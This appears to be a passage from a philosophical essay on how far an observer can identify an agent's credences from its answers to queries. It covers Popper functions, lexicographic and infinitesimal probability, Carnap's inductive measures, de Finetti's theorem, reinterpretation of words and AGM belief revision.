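Another way to represent such an agent, besides a Popper function, is a lexicographic probability system, which is a ranked list of probability functions. The agent uses the top function until it learns something that function gives probability zero, then moves down to the first one that gives the evidence positive probability. Ada's list is (1, 0, 0) followed by (0, 0.9, 0.1). Basu's *Bayesian updating rules and AGM belief revision* gives a reason to expect such lists by showing that an update rule has this form exactly when it agrees with conditionalization, follows the standard theory of belief revision in choosing which worlds remain possible, and meets a weak condition about reaching the same result by different routes.

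Another approach uses infinitesimals, which are numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, Ada's credences could be 1 − ε in the desk, 0.9ε in the car and 0.1ε in the coat. Given "car or coat", the credence in the car is 0.9ε / ε, or 0.9. No world has a credence of exactly zero, so the ratio formula always works. The observer hears each result rounded to the nearest real number.

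With finitely many worlds, an observer can recover an agent's ranked list from the conditional answers, provided that no world has a positive probability in more than one function on the list. Halpern proves that in this case a Popper function corresponds to exactly one list. Without that condition, other lists can fit the same answers. Ada's second function could be (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), for example, and all the answers in the table would stay the same.

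Infinitesimal credences are never unique for an agent like Ada, because 2ε or ε² would fit her answers as well as ε does. Her answers determine only a class of infinitesimal functions whose conditional probabilities differ by at most an infinitesimal. Brickhill and Horsten (2016), in *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability*, prove a similar match for one family of infinitesimal functions and conclude that the three representations are, in a good sense, interchangeable.

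Halpern is more cautious, because functions in the same class can lead to different choices. Suppose one agent gives heads a credence of 1/2 + ε and tails 1/2 − ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal, while another gives each exactly 1/2. They give the same real-number answers to every conditional query. But the first agent would rather win £1 on heads than £1 on tails, and would prefer tails if its prize went up by any real amount. No Popper function can represent this preference.

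Some differences in credences do not affect choices either. Halpern describes two events that each have infinitesimal probability ε. They are independent if the probability that both happen is ε², but not if it is ε³. An agent would rank all bets with real-valued prizes the same way in both cases, so the observer cannot tell from such bets whether the agent treats the events as exactly independent.

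The representations also stop being equivalent when there are infinitely many worlds. In a lottery with one ticket for every natural number, an agent might regard any two tickets as equally likely. A Popper function can give each ticket probability zero and still give each of two tickets probability 1/2 given that one of them wins. A ranked list cannot do this, because some function on the list would have to give every ticket the same positive probability, and enough tickets would take the total above 1. Infinitesimals can represent the agent by giving each ticket probability ε. Halpern notes that Popper functions and suitable ranked lists match again if both are countably additive, which means that for any infinite sequence of events, no two of which can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. This lottery violates countable additivity,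 so an observer who assumes countable additivity excludes this agent from the start.

Game theorists now also combine these tools. *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) gives a player a separate infinitesimal-valued function for each thing the player might learn, and compares this with an earlier model in which each conditional belief is a ranked list. For such players, an ordinary number doesn't fully describe even a single conditional belief.

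### Revising more than once

A single Popper function describes only how an agent would revise its present credences. Suppose Ada learns that the key is in the car, and later learns that it is in the desk or the coat. We cannot find her new credences by conditioning on both pieces of evidence, because they contradict each other and a Popper function has no value for a contradictory condition. Lindström and Rabinowicz note that her credences should still be defined, since each piece of evidence is consistent on its own.

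One solution is to use the revision operation described above, which supplies another Popper function for Ada's new credences after she revises. An observer would then need a Popper function for every set of credences Ada might reach. Alternatively, learning could change the whole Popper function. Lindström and Rabinowicz suggest requiring that the new function's values given a tautology equal the old function's values given the evidence, but this leaves open the new function's values given other propositions.

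Ranked lists do not solve the problem by themselves. Conditioning a list on "car" removes every other world from every function on it, so nothing remains for Ada to fall back on. Hansson (2023), in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision*, calls the general difficulty the accumulation problem: an agent that conditionalizes keeps gaining certainties and can never lose one. Hansson's remedy is to leave an infinitesimal credence δ on whatever the agent has just rejected. After learning E, the new credence in H is

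(1 − δ) × P(H | E) + δ × P(H | not E).

Consider an agent whose credences that a key is in the desk, the car and the coat are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In Hansson's model, if the agent learns that the key is in the desk, these become 1 − δ, 0.6δ and 0.4δ, where δ is infinitesimal. If it then learns that this was a mistake, its credences in the car and the coat rise to about 0.6 and 0.4. An observer who met the agent while it was sure of the desk could recover the old ratio of 3 to 2 between the car and the coat by asking what it would think if the desk were empty. Hansson uses infinitesimals as a modelling device and does not suggest that people actually have infinitesimal credences.

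Going back to earlier opinions in this way is not always reasonable. *When is an example a counterexample?* (Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn, 2013) discusses a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Two fair coins are in separate boxes. Alice reports that coin 1 shows heads, and Bert reports that coin 2 shows heads. Two witnesses more reliable than Alice and Bert then report that both coins show tails. Finally Elmer, the most reliable witness, reports that coin 1 shows heads. It seems natural to conclude that coin 1 shows heads and coin 2 shows tails, because Elmer said nothing about coin 2. But under one proposed rule for repeated revision, the agent treats Elmer's report as if the "both tails" reports had never come, and so believes that both coins show heads. Hansson's formula gives the same result if the agent treats the three rounds of reports as facts and applies the formula to each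 in turn.

Pacuit and colleagues argue that the trouble comes from leaving the reports out of the model. Their model includes what each witness says and how reliable each one is. If the agent thinks the reports are independent, ordinary conditionalization then makes heads for coin 1 and tails for coin 2 highly probable. If the agent thinks the coins or the reports are connected, a different answer may be right. So to predict repeated revisions, an observer has to know how the agent thinks it came to receive its evidence, as well as what it would believe after each single surprise.

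### Are there always precise answers to recover?

In *On the Imprecision of Full Conditional Probabilities*, Wheeler and Cozman object to taking conditional probability as basic. They argue that some conditional probabilities may have no precise value even when someone has specified a model in all the usual ways. They work with a close relative of Popper functions and say their points apply to both.

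In their first example, a fair coin has probability 1/2 of heads, 1/2 of tails and zero of landing on its edge, which is half amber and half blue. The result decides which coin is tossed next. After heads, the next coin's edge is one-third amber and two-thirds blue. After tails the proportions are reversed, and after an edge they are equal. How likely is it that the first toss was heads and the second landed on the blue part of its edge, given that exactly one of the two tosses landed on an edge?

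There are three ways to get exactly one edge: an edge and then a face, heads and then an edge, or tails and then an edge. If v is the probability of heads and then an edge, given exactly one edge, the answer is 2v/3. The description doesn't determine v, so the answer can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. If every toss had the same positive chance of landing on an edge, however small, v would be 1/4 and the answer would be 1/6. When that chance is zero, the description doesn't specify how likely an edge after heads is compared with an edge after tails or on the first toss.

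Their other example involves two propositions, P and F, that are independent and each have probability 1/2. One expert is certain that A is true exactly when P is, another that C is true exactly when F is, and a third that B is true exactly when both P and F are. Suppose we learn that A and C are true and B is false. At least one expert must be wrong, and the probability of P depends on how likely each is to be wrong. P is almost certainly false if the expert on A is by far the most likely to be wrong, and almost certainly true if that expert is by far the least likely. Wheeler and Cozman show that the probability of P can be anything from 0 to 1, and that none of the four kinds of independence assumption they examine narrows it to a single value.

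Wheeler and Cozman reject the reply that the modeller simply has to specify more, because we would normally calculate the extra numbers from a model rather than supply them. They also argue that insisting on precision can force an agent to take sides. In the example with the experts, one of the independence assumptions excludes the function that gives P a probability of 1/2, so an agent that accepts the assumption could not use that function to express complete uncertainty. They prefer to represent such an agent by a set of conditional probability functions.

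Their examples are cases of partial identification for an observer, because many complete Popper functions fit the same list of ordinary answers, even though each function has exactly one value for every query with a consistent condition. If the agent has a settled view, the observer can find it by asking directly how likely heads and then an edge is, given exactly one edge. The observer should not calculate the answer instead, because the figure of 1/6 depends on an assumption about edges that the agent may not share. But the agent may never have compared the different ways of getting an edge. It might still give a number when asked, and that number would be an opinion formed in response to the question. If it declines, the range from 0 to 2/3 may completely describe what it thinks.

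## Can different probability functions give the same answers?

So far, several probability functions have fitted the same answers because no query connected some of the worlds, or because the agent gave some worlds a credence of zero. Even when every world has a positive credence and the observer can choose any condition, the answers may not settle the function. They may be too coarse or cover only a few of the events the agent has credences about, or the observer may misunderstand the agent's words. We can build examples of these cases from Rudolf Carnap's work on probability functions for simple formal languages.

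### Carnap's measures

Carnap's simplest languages have one predicate and names for a number of individuals. For example, the individuals could be four tosses of a coin and the predicate "lands heads". A state-description gives the result of every toss, and the 16 state-descriptions are the worlds. A structure-description gives only the number of heads, so there are five. The structure-description "three heads" covers four state-descriptions, one for each toss that could be the tail.

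Carnap, in *On Inductive Logic*, builds a function in two steps. We first give every state-description a positive number, so that the numbers add up to 1. This is a regular measure function, m, and its value for any other consistent sentence is the sum of its values for the state-descriptions in which that sentence is true. The matching confirmation function is

c(h, e) = m(e and h) / m(e).

This is the usual formula for conditional credence. If m gives an agent's credences, the values of c are its answers to conditional queries, and the observer wants to recover m.

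Under Carnap's symmetry requirement for starting functions, state-descriptions with the same number of heads get the same value. The requirement doesn't determine how to divide the total among the five structure-descriptions. The table shows two ways to divide it.

| Heads | State-descriptions | Uniform measure, for each | m*, for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
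| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

The uniform measure treats all 16 state-descriptions alike. Carnap's m* gives each structure-description 1/5 and divides that equally among its state-descriptions.

Suppose the first three tosses land heads. Two state-descriptions remain, one with a fourth head and one with a tail. The uniform measure gives them 1/16 each, so the credence in a fourth head is 1/2, just as it was at the start. Under m* they have 1/5 and 1/20, so the credence is 4/5. In general, after s successes in n trials, the confirmation function c* based on m* gives a credence of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in another success, while the uniform measure always gives 1/2. After 100 heads in a row, c* gives 101/102. Carnap rejected the uniform measure because an agent that used it would never let experience affect its expectations.

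Van Horn (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, which sets out four requirements for extending logic to degrees of plausibility and proves that only the uniform measure meets them all. One requirement is that irrelevant information should make no difference, where a statement counts as irrelevant if it shares no basic sentence with the hypothesis or the existing premises. By that standard the first toss is irrelevant to the second, so c* violates the requirement when it raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 after one head. In Van Horn's system, anyone who thinks the tosses are connected has to state the connection in the premises.

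Carnap and Van Horn both ask which probability functions are reasonable. Carnap did not claim that c* was the only adequate function, and French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, argues that Carnap was looking for inductive logics that were good enough for their purpose rather than the single correct one. An observer wants to know which function an agent actually has, reasonable or not. Using Carnap's constructions to test whether an agent's answers identify its function therefore goes beyond the question he was asking.

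The uniform measure and m* give different probabilities for a head on the second toss given a head on the first, but they agree on some other queries. Both give 1/2 for a head on any single toss, and both give 3/4 for a head on the first toss given that exactly three of the four tosses landed heads. The latter is an example of what Carnap calls direct inference, which is reasoning from a whole population to a sample of it. He notes that all symmetrical functions give the same results for direct inference, so an observer who asked only questions of this kind could not distinguish between agents with different symmetrical functions.

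### Answers that report only certainty

Suppose the agent gives no numbers and says only whether it is certain of H given E. With four tosses, there are 65,535 consistent conditions and 65,536 possible hypotheses, which makes more than four billion queries. All regular probability functions give the same answer to every query.

An agent is certain of H given E, meaning P(H | E) is 1, exactly when P(E and not H) is 0. A regular function gives zero only to a proposition that is true in no world, so a regular agent is certain of H given E exactly when E entails H. An agent that uses c*, one that uses the uniform measure and one that is 99.9 per cent sure of four heads will therefore all give the same answers. An observer can learn from these answers which worlds the agent recognises as possible, but not how it divides its credence among them. If the agent might not be regular, the observer also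 learns which worlds it has ruled out, but the proportions among the others remain unknown.

Carnap noticed that regular functions have very little in common. The theorems that hold for all of them fix a value only in special cases, where it is 0 or 1. Otherwise, they are used to calculate new values from given ones. Some comparisons also hold for every regular function. For instance, a head on the first toss is always at least as likely given "the first or the second toss landed heads" as it was before. Carnap found a purely logical definition of exactly those comparisons on which all regular functions agree. An observer who already knows that the agent is regular learns nothing by asking about these comparisons.

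Carnap found a similar gap in logic. In *Formalization of Logic* (1943), he showed that the ordinary rules of inference do not fix the meanings of words such as "not" and "or", because they also allow what he called non-normal interpretations. Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016), in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, describe one that counts every tautology as true and every other sentence as false. This interpretation respects the rules, because whatever follows from tautologies is also a tautology. But it counts "heads or not heads" as true and both "heads" and "not heads" as false.

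If we replace "true" with "certain", we have a description of an agent with a regular function and no evidence. It is certain that the coin will land heads or not heads, but is not certain of either. "And" behaves normally in both settings, since "A and B" is true on any of Carnap's non-normal interpretations exactly when A and B are both true on it, and an agent is certain of "A and B" exactly when it is certain of each. An observer who mistook the agent's certainties for a complete list of what it thinks true would therefore find that it reasons classically but seems to understand "or" oddly. The apparent oddness disappears once we allow for credences between 0 and 1.

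Bonnay and Westerståhl solve the logical problem by assuming that at least one sentence is false and that the truth value of a compound sentence depends only on the truth values of its parts. The interpretation just described violates the second assumption, because "heads" and "heads and not heads" are both false under it, but only the negation of the second is true. In *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, Murzi and Topey object that this solution brings in outside facts about meaning, when the original claim was that our use of logical words is enough to fix what they mean. They prefer a stricter standard for when a rule of inference is valid.

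The assumption about compound sentences cannot help an observer recover credences, because it is false of any uncertain agent. If certainty worked that way, the agent would be certain of either each proposition or its negation, so it would have no intermediate credences. An agent's credences in A and B also don't determine its credence in "A or B". If both are 0.5, its credence in "A or B" can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

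The observer needs a richer kind of answer, though it need not be a number. Suppose the agent will say whether heads is more or less likely than a spinner stopping in a sector of a given size. Each answer can halve the range in which the agent's credence in heads lies, so ten answers can narrow it to a width of about 0.001. The observer must assume, however, that the agent's credences about the spinner are proportional to the sectors' sizes.

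### One answer that fixes everything

Exact numbers can go a long way if the observer already knows what type of function the agent has. In 1952 Carnap published a family of functions called the λ-continuum. For a coin, after s heads in n tosses, each function in the family gives the next head a probability of

(s + λ/2) / (n + λ).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency, s/n, and the starting value of 1/2, where λ is the number of observations the starting value counts as. Setting λ to 2 gives c*. The larger λ is, the more slowly the agent learns, and as λ approaches infinity the function approaches the uniform measure. Setting λ to 0 gives the observed frequency. Carnap had already criticised that rule, because an agent that followed it would become certain of a fourth head after seeing three.

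The observer can find λ with one query. If the agent gives the answer q for a second head after a first, then q = (1 + λ/2)/(1 + λ), and rearranging this gives

λ = (1 − q) / (q − 1/2).

An answer of 2/3 means λ is 2, and an answer of 0.6 means λ is 4. λ then determines the agent's answers to all other queries about the tosses. The method works less well for an agent that learns slowly. If such an agent answers 0.51, rounded to two decimal places, λ could be anywhere from about 32 to 99.

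The observer can do this only by assuming that the agent belongs to the family. Wakker (2013), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, shows what that assumption amounts to, using an agent that chooses treatments for a series of patients, each with one of several diseases. Wakker assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that evidence changes its probabilities but not its utilities, so that choices can reveal the probabilities. Three further conditions concern learning:

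- Seeing a patient with some disease makes a bet that the next patient has it more attractive.
- The order in which the agent sees the patients doesn't matter.
- For a bet on one disease, it makes no difference which of the other diseases an earlier patient had.

With at least three diseases, an agent's choices meet these conditions exactly when its probabilities follow Carnap's formula for some positive λ, with any positive starting probabilities in place of 1/2. The choices uniquely determine λ and the starting probabilities. If the agent initially gives flu a probability of 0.3 and raises this to 0.44 after seeing one patient with flu, λ is (1 − 0.44)/(0.44 − 0.3), or 4.

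Wakker acknowledges that the third condition will often be unsuitable. If two diseases have a common cause, a case of one is better evidence for the other than a case of some unrelated disease. When there are only two outcomes, as with a coin, the condition is empty because there is only one "other" outcome to observe, so the theorem doesn't apply. An agent that learns from each toss and ignores the order of the tosses may have credences outside the λ-continuum.

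### Three agents who agree about three tosses

Una, Tom and Fay each think that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias p, its probability of landing heads on any toss. Una spreads her credence evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1, which gives the same answers as c*. Tom gives credence 1/2 to each of the biases 1/2 ± 1/(2√3), or about 0.789 and 0.211. Fay has credence 2/3 that the coin is fair, 1/6 that it has two heads and 1/6 that it has two tails.

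| Heads so far, with no tails | Una | Tom | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.778 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.917 | 0.789 | 0.998 |

They agree on every query about the first three tosses, including those in which some tosses land tails. If the bias is p, a particular sequence of three results with a heads and 3 − a tails has probability pᵃ(1 − p)³⁻ᵃ. An agent that is unsure of p should average this expression over its credences about p. Multiplied out, the expression contains no power higher than p³, so the agent's credences in all eight sequences depend only on its averages for p, p² and p³, which are the first three moments of its credences about the bias. For Una these are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

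We can construct Tom by looking for two equally likely biases, 1/2 + d and 1/2 − d, with the same three moments:

average of p = 1/2, whatever d is;

average of p² = 1/4 + d², which equals 1/3 if d² = 1/12;

average of p³ = 1/8 + 3d²/2, which is then 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

The second line gives d = 1/(2√3), and with this value the third moment also matches. Una and Tom both have credence 1/4 in three heads, 1/4 in three tails and 1/12 in each of the six mixed sequences. Since they agree on all eight worlds, they agree on every conditional query about them.

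Their fourth moments differ. Una's is 1/5, and Tom's is 1/16 + 3d²/2 + d⁴ = 7/36. Both have a credence of 1/4 that the first three tosses all land heads, so after three heads Una's credence in another is (1/5)/(1/4) = 4/5, and Tom's is (7/36)/(1/4) = 7/9. Fay's first three moments are also 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, but her fourth is 5/24, so her credence in a fourth head is 5/6.

Tom's and Fay's answers are the lowest and highest possible for anyone who thinks the coin has a fixed bias and agrees with Una about three tosses. Since (p² − p + 1/6)² is never negative, its average is at least zero, and substituting the first three moments shows that the fourth is at least 7/36. The average of p(1 − p)(p − 1/2)² is also at least zero, so the fourth moment is at most 5/24. The next answer must therefore be between 0.778 and 0.833, a fairly narrow range, but agreement about three tosses reveals much less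 about what the agent would think after a long run of heads. After ten heads, Fay is nearly certain that the coin always lands heads, while Tom's answer can never exceed 0.789, the higher of the only two biases he considers possible.

Asking about a fourth toss would separate these three agents, but others would agree about four tosses and disagree about a fifth. In *Learning Populations of Parameters*, Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) study a version of this problem in which a statistician has many coins with different biases and tosses each one t times. The results depend only on the first t moments of the distribution of biases, so even an unlimited supply of coins gives no information about the higher moments. They measure the difference between two distributions by the smallest average distance that probability must move along the scale of biases to turn one into the other. Una's and Tom's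 distributions are about 0.13 apart. Among distributions with the same first t moments, some pairs are at least 1/(2t) apart, and no pair is more than π/t apart. With 100 tosses, these figures are 0.005 and about 0.031. Longer queries therefore leave less room for disagreement, but no fixed length rules it out.

### Why all the finite queries together are enough

An observer who could ask about every finite number of tosses would be able to recover an agent's credences about the bias exactly. This follows from a theorem of de Finetti's about exchangeable credences, which depend on how many tosses land heads but not on their order. Alam (2019), in *A nonstandard proof of de Finetti's theorem*, states it for an infinite series of trials with two outcomes. If the credences about the series are exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that,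 for every k and every sequence of k results with a heads,

P(sequence) = ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ᵃ dμ(p).

As long as the order of results never matters to the agent, its credences about the tosses are the same as if it were unsure of a fixed bias and had the distribution μ over the bias's possible values, even if it has never thought about biases.

The proof that there is only one such distribution uses moments. The agent's credence in k heads in a row is the k-th moment of μ, and the observer can calculate it by multiplying the answers to simple queries. Una's credence in three heads in a row, for example, is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. Doing this for every k gives all the moments, which determine the average of every polynomial in p. By a theorem of Karl Weierstrass, polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as we like. So the moments also determine the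 average of every continuous function, and only one distribution can have those averages. Finding a distribution on an interval from its moments is called the Hausdorff moment problem. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (Kirsch, 2018) also uses moments to prove that μ exists.

A few agents can be identified much sooner. Suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in heads and still has credence 1/2 after seeing one head. Its first two moments are 1/2 and 1/4, so its credences about the bias have a variance of 1/4 − (1/2)² = 0, and it must be certain that the coin is fair. Two answers are therefore enough to identify an agent that uses the uniform measure, but not one that learns.

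Even this depends on the series being infinite. *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures* (2015) points out that exchangeable credences about a finite series need not correspond to any distribution over biases.

One example is the earlier agent that is certain three coins will show an even number of heads. It gives the same first two answers as an agent that is sure the coin is fair, but after two heads it is certain of a tail. *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures* proves that a formula like de Finetti's still holds for a finite series if some of the weights on the biases can be negative, but those weights are typically not unique. A finite series also leaves the observer more uncertain. If Una's coin could be tossed only four times, an agent that agreed with her about the first three tosses could have any credence from 2/3 to 1 in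 a fourth head after three, instead of a credence between 7/9 and 5/6.

The observer could also ask about the whole series. Una has credence 0.2 that the long-run proportion of heads will be above 0.8, while Tom has credence 0. Fay has credence 1/6 that every toss will land heads, while the other two have credence 0. (Carnap's m* gives every purely general sentence about an infinite universe a value of 0 or 1.) These questions distinguish the three agents immediately. But no finite run of tosses could settle such a question, so the observer has to rely on what the agent says and cannot watch it learn the answer.

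Another option is to assume that the agent considers only a few biases. *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) cites a 1964 result by Blischke, which implies that queries about 2m − 1 tosses are necessary and sufficient if there are m possible biases. Three tosses are enough for two biases, and Fay's three biases require five. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (2022) notes that later work extended such results to trials with more than two outcomes.

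The recovered credences therefore depend on which family the observer assumes. From the same answers about three tosses, an observer who assumes two biases will recover Tom's credences, and one who assumes the λ-continuum will recover Una's. Each will find a single function that fits perfectly, so neither can tell from the answers which of them has made the wrong assumption.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same result to language models that classify an item several times. If each item belongs to one of two classes, three independent judgements per item are enough to estimate how common each class is and how often the model makes each kind of error. But the data would look the same if we swapped the names of the classes and changed the error rates to match. The paper removes this ambiguity by assuming that the two error rates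 add to less than 1.

### Changing what the words mean

We can swap names in the same way for any agent. Take the agent with credence 0.5 that a key is in the desk, 0.3 that it is in the car and 0.2 that it is in the coat. The observer has assumed that the agent uses these words as we do. Suppose instead that the agent uses "desk" for the coat, "car" for the desk and "coat" for the car.

| Word the agent uses | Its answer | Place, on the usual reading | Place, on the new reading |
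|---|---|---|---|
| "Desk" | 0.5 | Desk | Coat |
| "Car" | 0.3 | Car | Desk |
| "Coat" | 0.2 | Coat | Car |

On the new reading, the agent thinks the key is most likely in the coat. It would still answer 0.625 when asked about "desk" given "desk or car", and none of its other answers would change.

The construction works for any number of worlds. Let π be a permutation, a rule that sends each world to a world so that no two go to the same one, and write π(A) for the set of worlds to which π sends the worlds in A. Define a new function by P′(π(A)) = P(A), and let every sentence that meant A now mean π(A). Then for any H and E with P(E) above zero,

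P′(π(H) | π(E)) = P(π⁻¹(π(H and E))) / P(π⁻¹(π(E))) = P(H | E).

The left-hand side is the agent's answer on the new reading, and the right-hand side is its answer on the old one. Longer queries don't distinguish the two readings, and neither does the tautology query, since a tautology is true in every world on both. We can permute a Popper function in the same way, so queries about events of probability zero don't distinguish them either.

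The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a similar argument about language. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* summarises a version in which a permutation of the objects in the world makes the word "cat" apply to other things, perhaps cherries. Putnam did not accept that our words are so indeterminate, and used the argument against a form of realism that he thought led to this conclusion. David Lewis argues in *Putnam's Paradox* that starting with what people think, instead of what their words mean, would only move the problem elsewhere. An observer of credences would still have to say what makes a credence of 0.5 a credence about the desk.

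Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows how a permutation can affect learning. Something is grue if we examine it before a certain date and it is green, or if we don't and it is blue. Similarly, say that a coin toss lands "gheads" if it is one of the first three and lands heads, or is a later one and lands tails. After three heads, Una has credence 4/5 in a fourth head. An agent that applied c* to gheads instead would have credence 4/5 in a fourth ghead, which is a tail. If it used the word "heads" to mean gheads, its answers would be the same as Una's.

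Each of these agents treats all tosses alike in its own terms. But the second agent doesn't treat them alike in terms of heads and tails, since it gives three heads followed by a tail a credence of 1/5 and a tail followed by three heads only 1/30. Assuming that the agent's credences are symmetrical therefore rules out the second agent only if we also assume which predicate they are symmetrical about. Carnap accepted that degrees of confirmation are relative to a language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought Goodman's puzzle raises a practical question about which language to choose for inductive reasoning, such as whether its basic predicates should be purely descriptive, like "green", or should also mention times or places, like "grue".

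The choice of language can affect c* even without a strange predicate. Suppose an agent also has a predicate for whether the person tossing the coin is left-handed. There are now four basic kinds of toss instead of two, and two of the four are heads. Carnap's general formula gives the next head a probability of (s + 2)/(n + 4), so after one head the answer is 3/5 instead of 2/3. To predict the answers of an agent that uses c*, an observer therefore also needs to know which predicates the agent has. An observer who hears 3/5 cannot tell whether the agent is using c* with two predicates or the function with λ = 4 and only one, because the two agree on every query about heads and tails alone.

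General principles for choosing probabilities do not determine which reading is right. The renaming principle is a weak requirement that relabelling the possibilities should only relabel the results. *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* reports that several methods satisfy it, including maximum entropy, which chooses the most evenly spread function that fits the known constraints. Any method that satisfies the principle treats the two readings of the agent's words alike.

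In practice, an observer will usually try to establish what the agent's words mean first. We could put a key in a coat pocket, show it to the agent and ask where it is. If the agent says "desk", it is using the word differently from us. This test assumes that the agent sees what we see and reports it honestly, and it covers only the cases we have tried. An agent that uses "heads" to mean gheads would describe the first three tosses correctly, and we would not discover the difference until the fourth.

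Lewis's own solution was that some meanings are more eligible than others. *Representational scepticism* describes this as building on the idea that some properties are naturally better candidates for our words and thoughts to be about. On that view, an agent whose answers fit both heads and gheads is thinking about heads, because heads is the more natural property. An observer who accepts this can rule out the gheads reading before the fourth toss.

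## How much do all-or-nothing beliefs reveal?

Suppose the agent tells the observer only what it would believe outright after each piece of evidence. If the agent's credences are regular and it believes only what it is certain of, these answers reveal nothing about the proportions among those credences. They can reveal more if the agent is certain of things that may turn out to be false, or if it believes things without being certain of them.

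### Belief sets and the AGM postulates

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes all-or-nothing belief, an agent believes a proposition, disbelieves it or suspends judgement. The propositions it believes form its belief set, which must be consistent and contain everything that follows from its members. If there are finitely many worlds, one proposition in the set entails all the others, so the worlds where that proposition is true represent the whole set. An agent whose strongest belief is "desk or car" has ruled out the coat and suspends judgement between the desk and the car.

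The standard theory of how belief sets should change is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Its main postulates for an agent that learns a consistent proposition E are:

- **Success.** The agent believes E afterwards.
- **Consistency.** Its new beliefs do not contradict each other.
- **Inclusion.** It adopts no belief that does not follow from its old beliefs together with E.
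- **Preservation.** If E is compatible with its old beliefs, it keeps all of them.
- **Equivalence.** Logically equivalent pieces of evidence have the same effect.
- **Revision by conjunction.** If F is compatible with what the agent believes after learning E, then learning "E and F" has the same result as learning E and adding F and its consequences.

With finitely many worlds, an agent satisfies these postulates exactly when it sorts the worlds into tiers of plausibility and believes that the true world is in the highest tier the evidence leaves open. An observer who has the complete revision plan can work out the tiers but not the proportions within a tier. There are only 13 ways to sort three worlds into tiers.

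Ada and Ben, for example, are both certain of the desk but disagree about whether the car or the coat is the better second guess. If belief means certainty, each will believe only "car or coat" after finding the desk empty. Their revision plans are identical, although they would look in different places next.

### The same certainties, different revisions

A more serious difficulty is that two agents who are now certain of the same things can later become certain of different things. Lindström and Rabinowicz call this the Non-Uniqueness Problem. They start from Gärdenfors's suggestion that an agent's belief set consists of everything to which its probability function gives probability 1. To revise the belief set, we revise the function and take whatever then has probability 1. But many functions share the same certainties, and the axioms for revising probabilities allow them to yield different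 certainties after the same surprise.

Their example is a pair of agents, Castor and Pollux, who have the same policies for revising beliefs. To fill in the details, suppose both are certain that Ann and Bob are at home. Castor thinks it very likely that Ann's car is in the drive and unlikely that Bob's is, while Pollux thinks the opposite. They then learn that Ann and Bob are not both at home. Castor may still believe that Ann is at home, and Pollux may still believe that Bob is. An observer who knew only their shared policies and what they were certain of could not have predicted this difference.

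Lindström and Rabinowicz consider five responses.

1. We could require functions with the same certainties to have the same certainties after every revision. This is consistent with the axioms, because all agents could fall back on a single common list of functions when something surprises them. But the requirement rules out Castor and Pollux, who seem perfectly reasonable.

2. The revised belief set could contain only what all the candidate functions agree on. Then the official result might not be the belief set of any actual agent, since Castor and Pollux would each believe something more. This approach also violates revision by conjunction unless we add a further principle, which has little independent appeal.

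3. We could choose one probability function to represent each belief set. The difficulty is that the choice is arbitrary, and a bad choice can make repeated revisions of the beliefs drift away from repeated revisions of the probabilities.

4. Revision could be a relation that allows several results from the same beliefs and evidence. However, this loses information about sequences of revisions. A belief set might be reachable in two permitted steps even though no single agent could take both, because each step relies on a different probability function.

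5. We could treat the whole belief state as basic, the option already mentioned for Ada and Ben. The problem then disappears, but so does the idea that revision operates on sets of beliefs. The observer sees one output of a state that remains hidden.

They prefer the last two responses, or some combination of them, but they prove a theorem about the third that is more discouraging for an observer. For any AGM revision operation on belief sets that finitely many propositions can sum up, and any regular probability function Q, there is a way of revising probabilities that reproduces the whole operation when each belief set is represented by Q conditional on its contents. Since Q can be any regular function, AGM revisions of certainties don't constrain the proportions.

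Olsson (2007), in *Lindström and Rabinowicz on relational belief revision*, objects that the relational approach doesn't solve the original problem, because an agent ends up with one belief state and a theory of revision should specify which one. If several results are equally good, the agent would have to pick one arbitrarily, which is fine when choosing between an apple and a banana but irrational when deciding what to believe. Olsson argues that someone who found evolutionary theory and creationism equally promising should believe only what the two theories have in common and keep investigating.

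This is a strong objection to using the relation to guide agents, but it does not count against using it to describe what an observer knows. Lindström and Rabinowicz themselves explain the relation as the set of results that are possible when one knows the agent's policy and beliefs but not its full probability function. The observer will still have two predictions even if Castor has no choice to make.

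### Believing without being certain

Agents also believe things they are not certain of. When they do, the boundary between what they believe and what they suspend judgement on can reveal something about their credences. To infer credences from this boundary, the observer needs an acceptance rule, which takes a probability function and returns a belief set.

The simplest rule linking credences to all-or-nothing beliefs is the Lockean threshold rule, which says that an agent believes a proposition when their credence in it is high enough. An agent who follows this rule may not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and those beliefs can be jointly inconsistent. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and a threshold of 0.99, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, and also believes that one of them will win.

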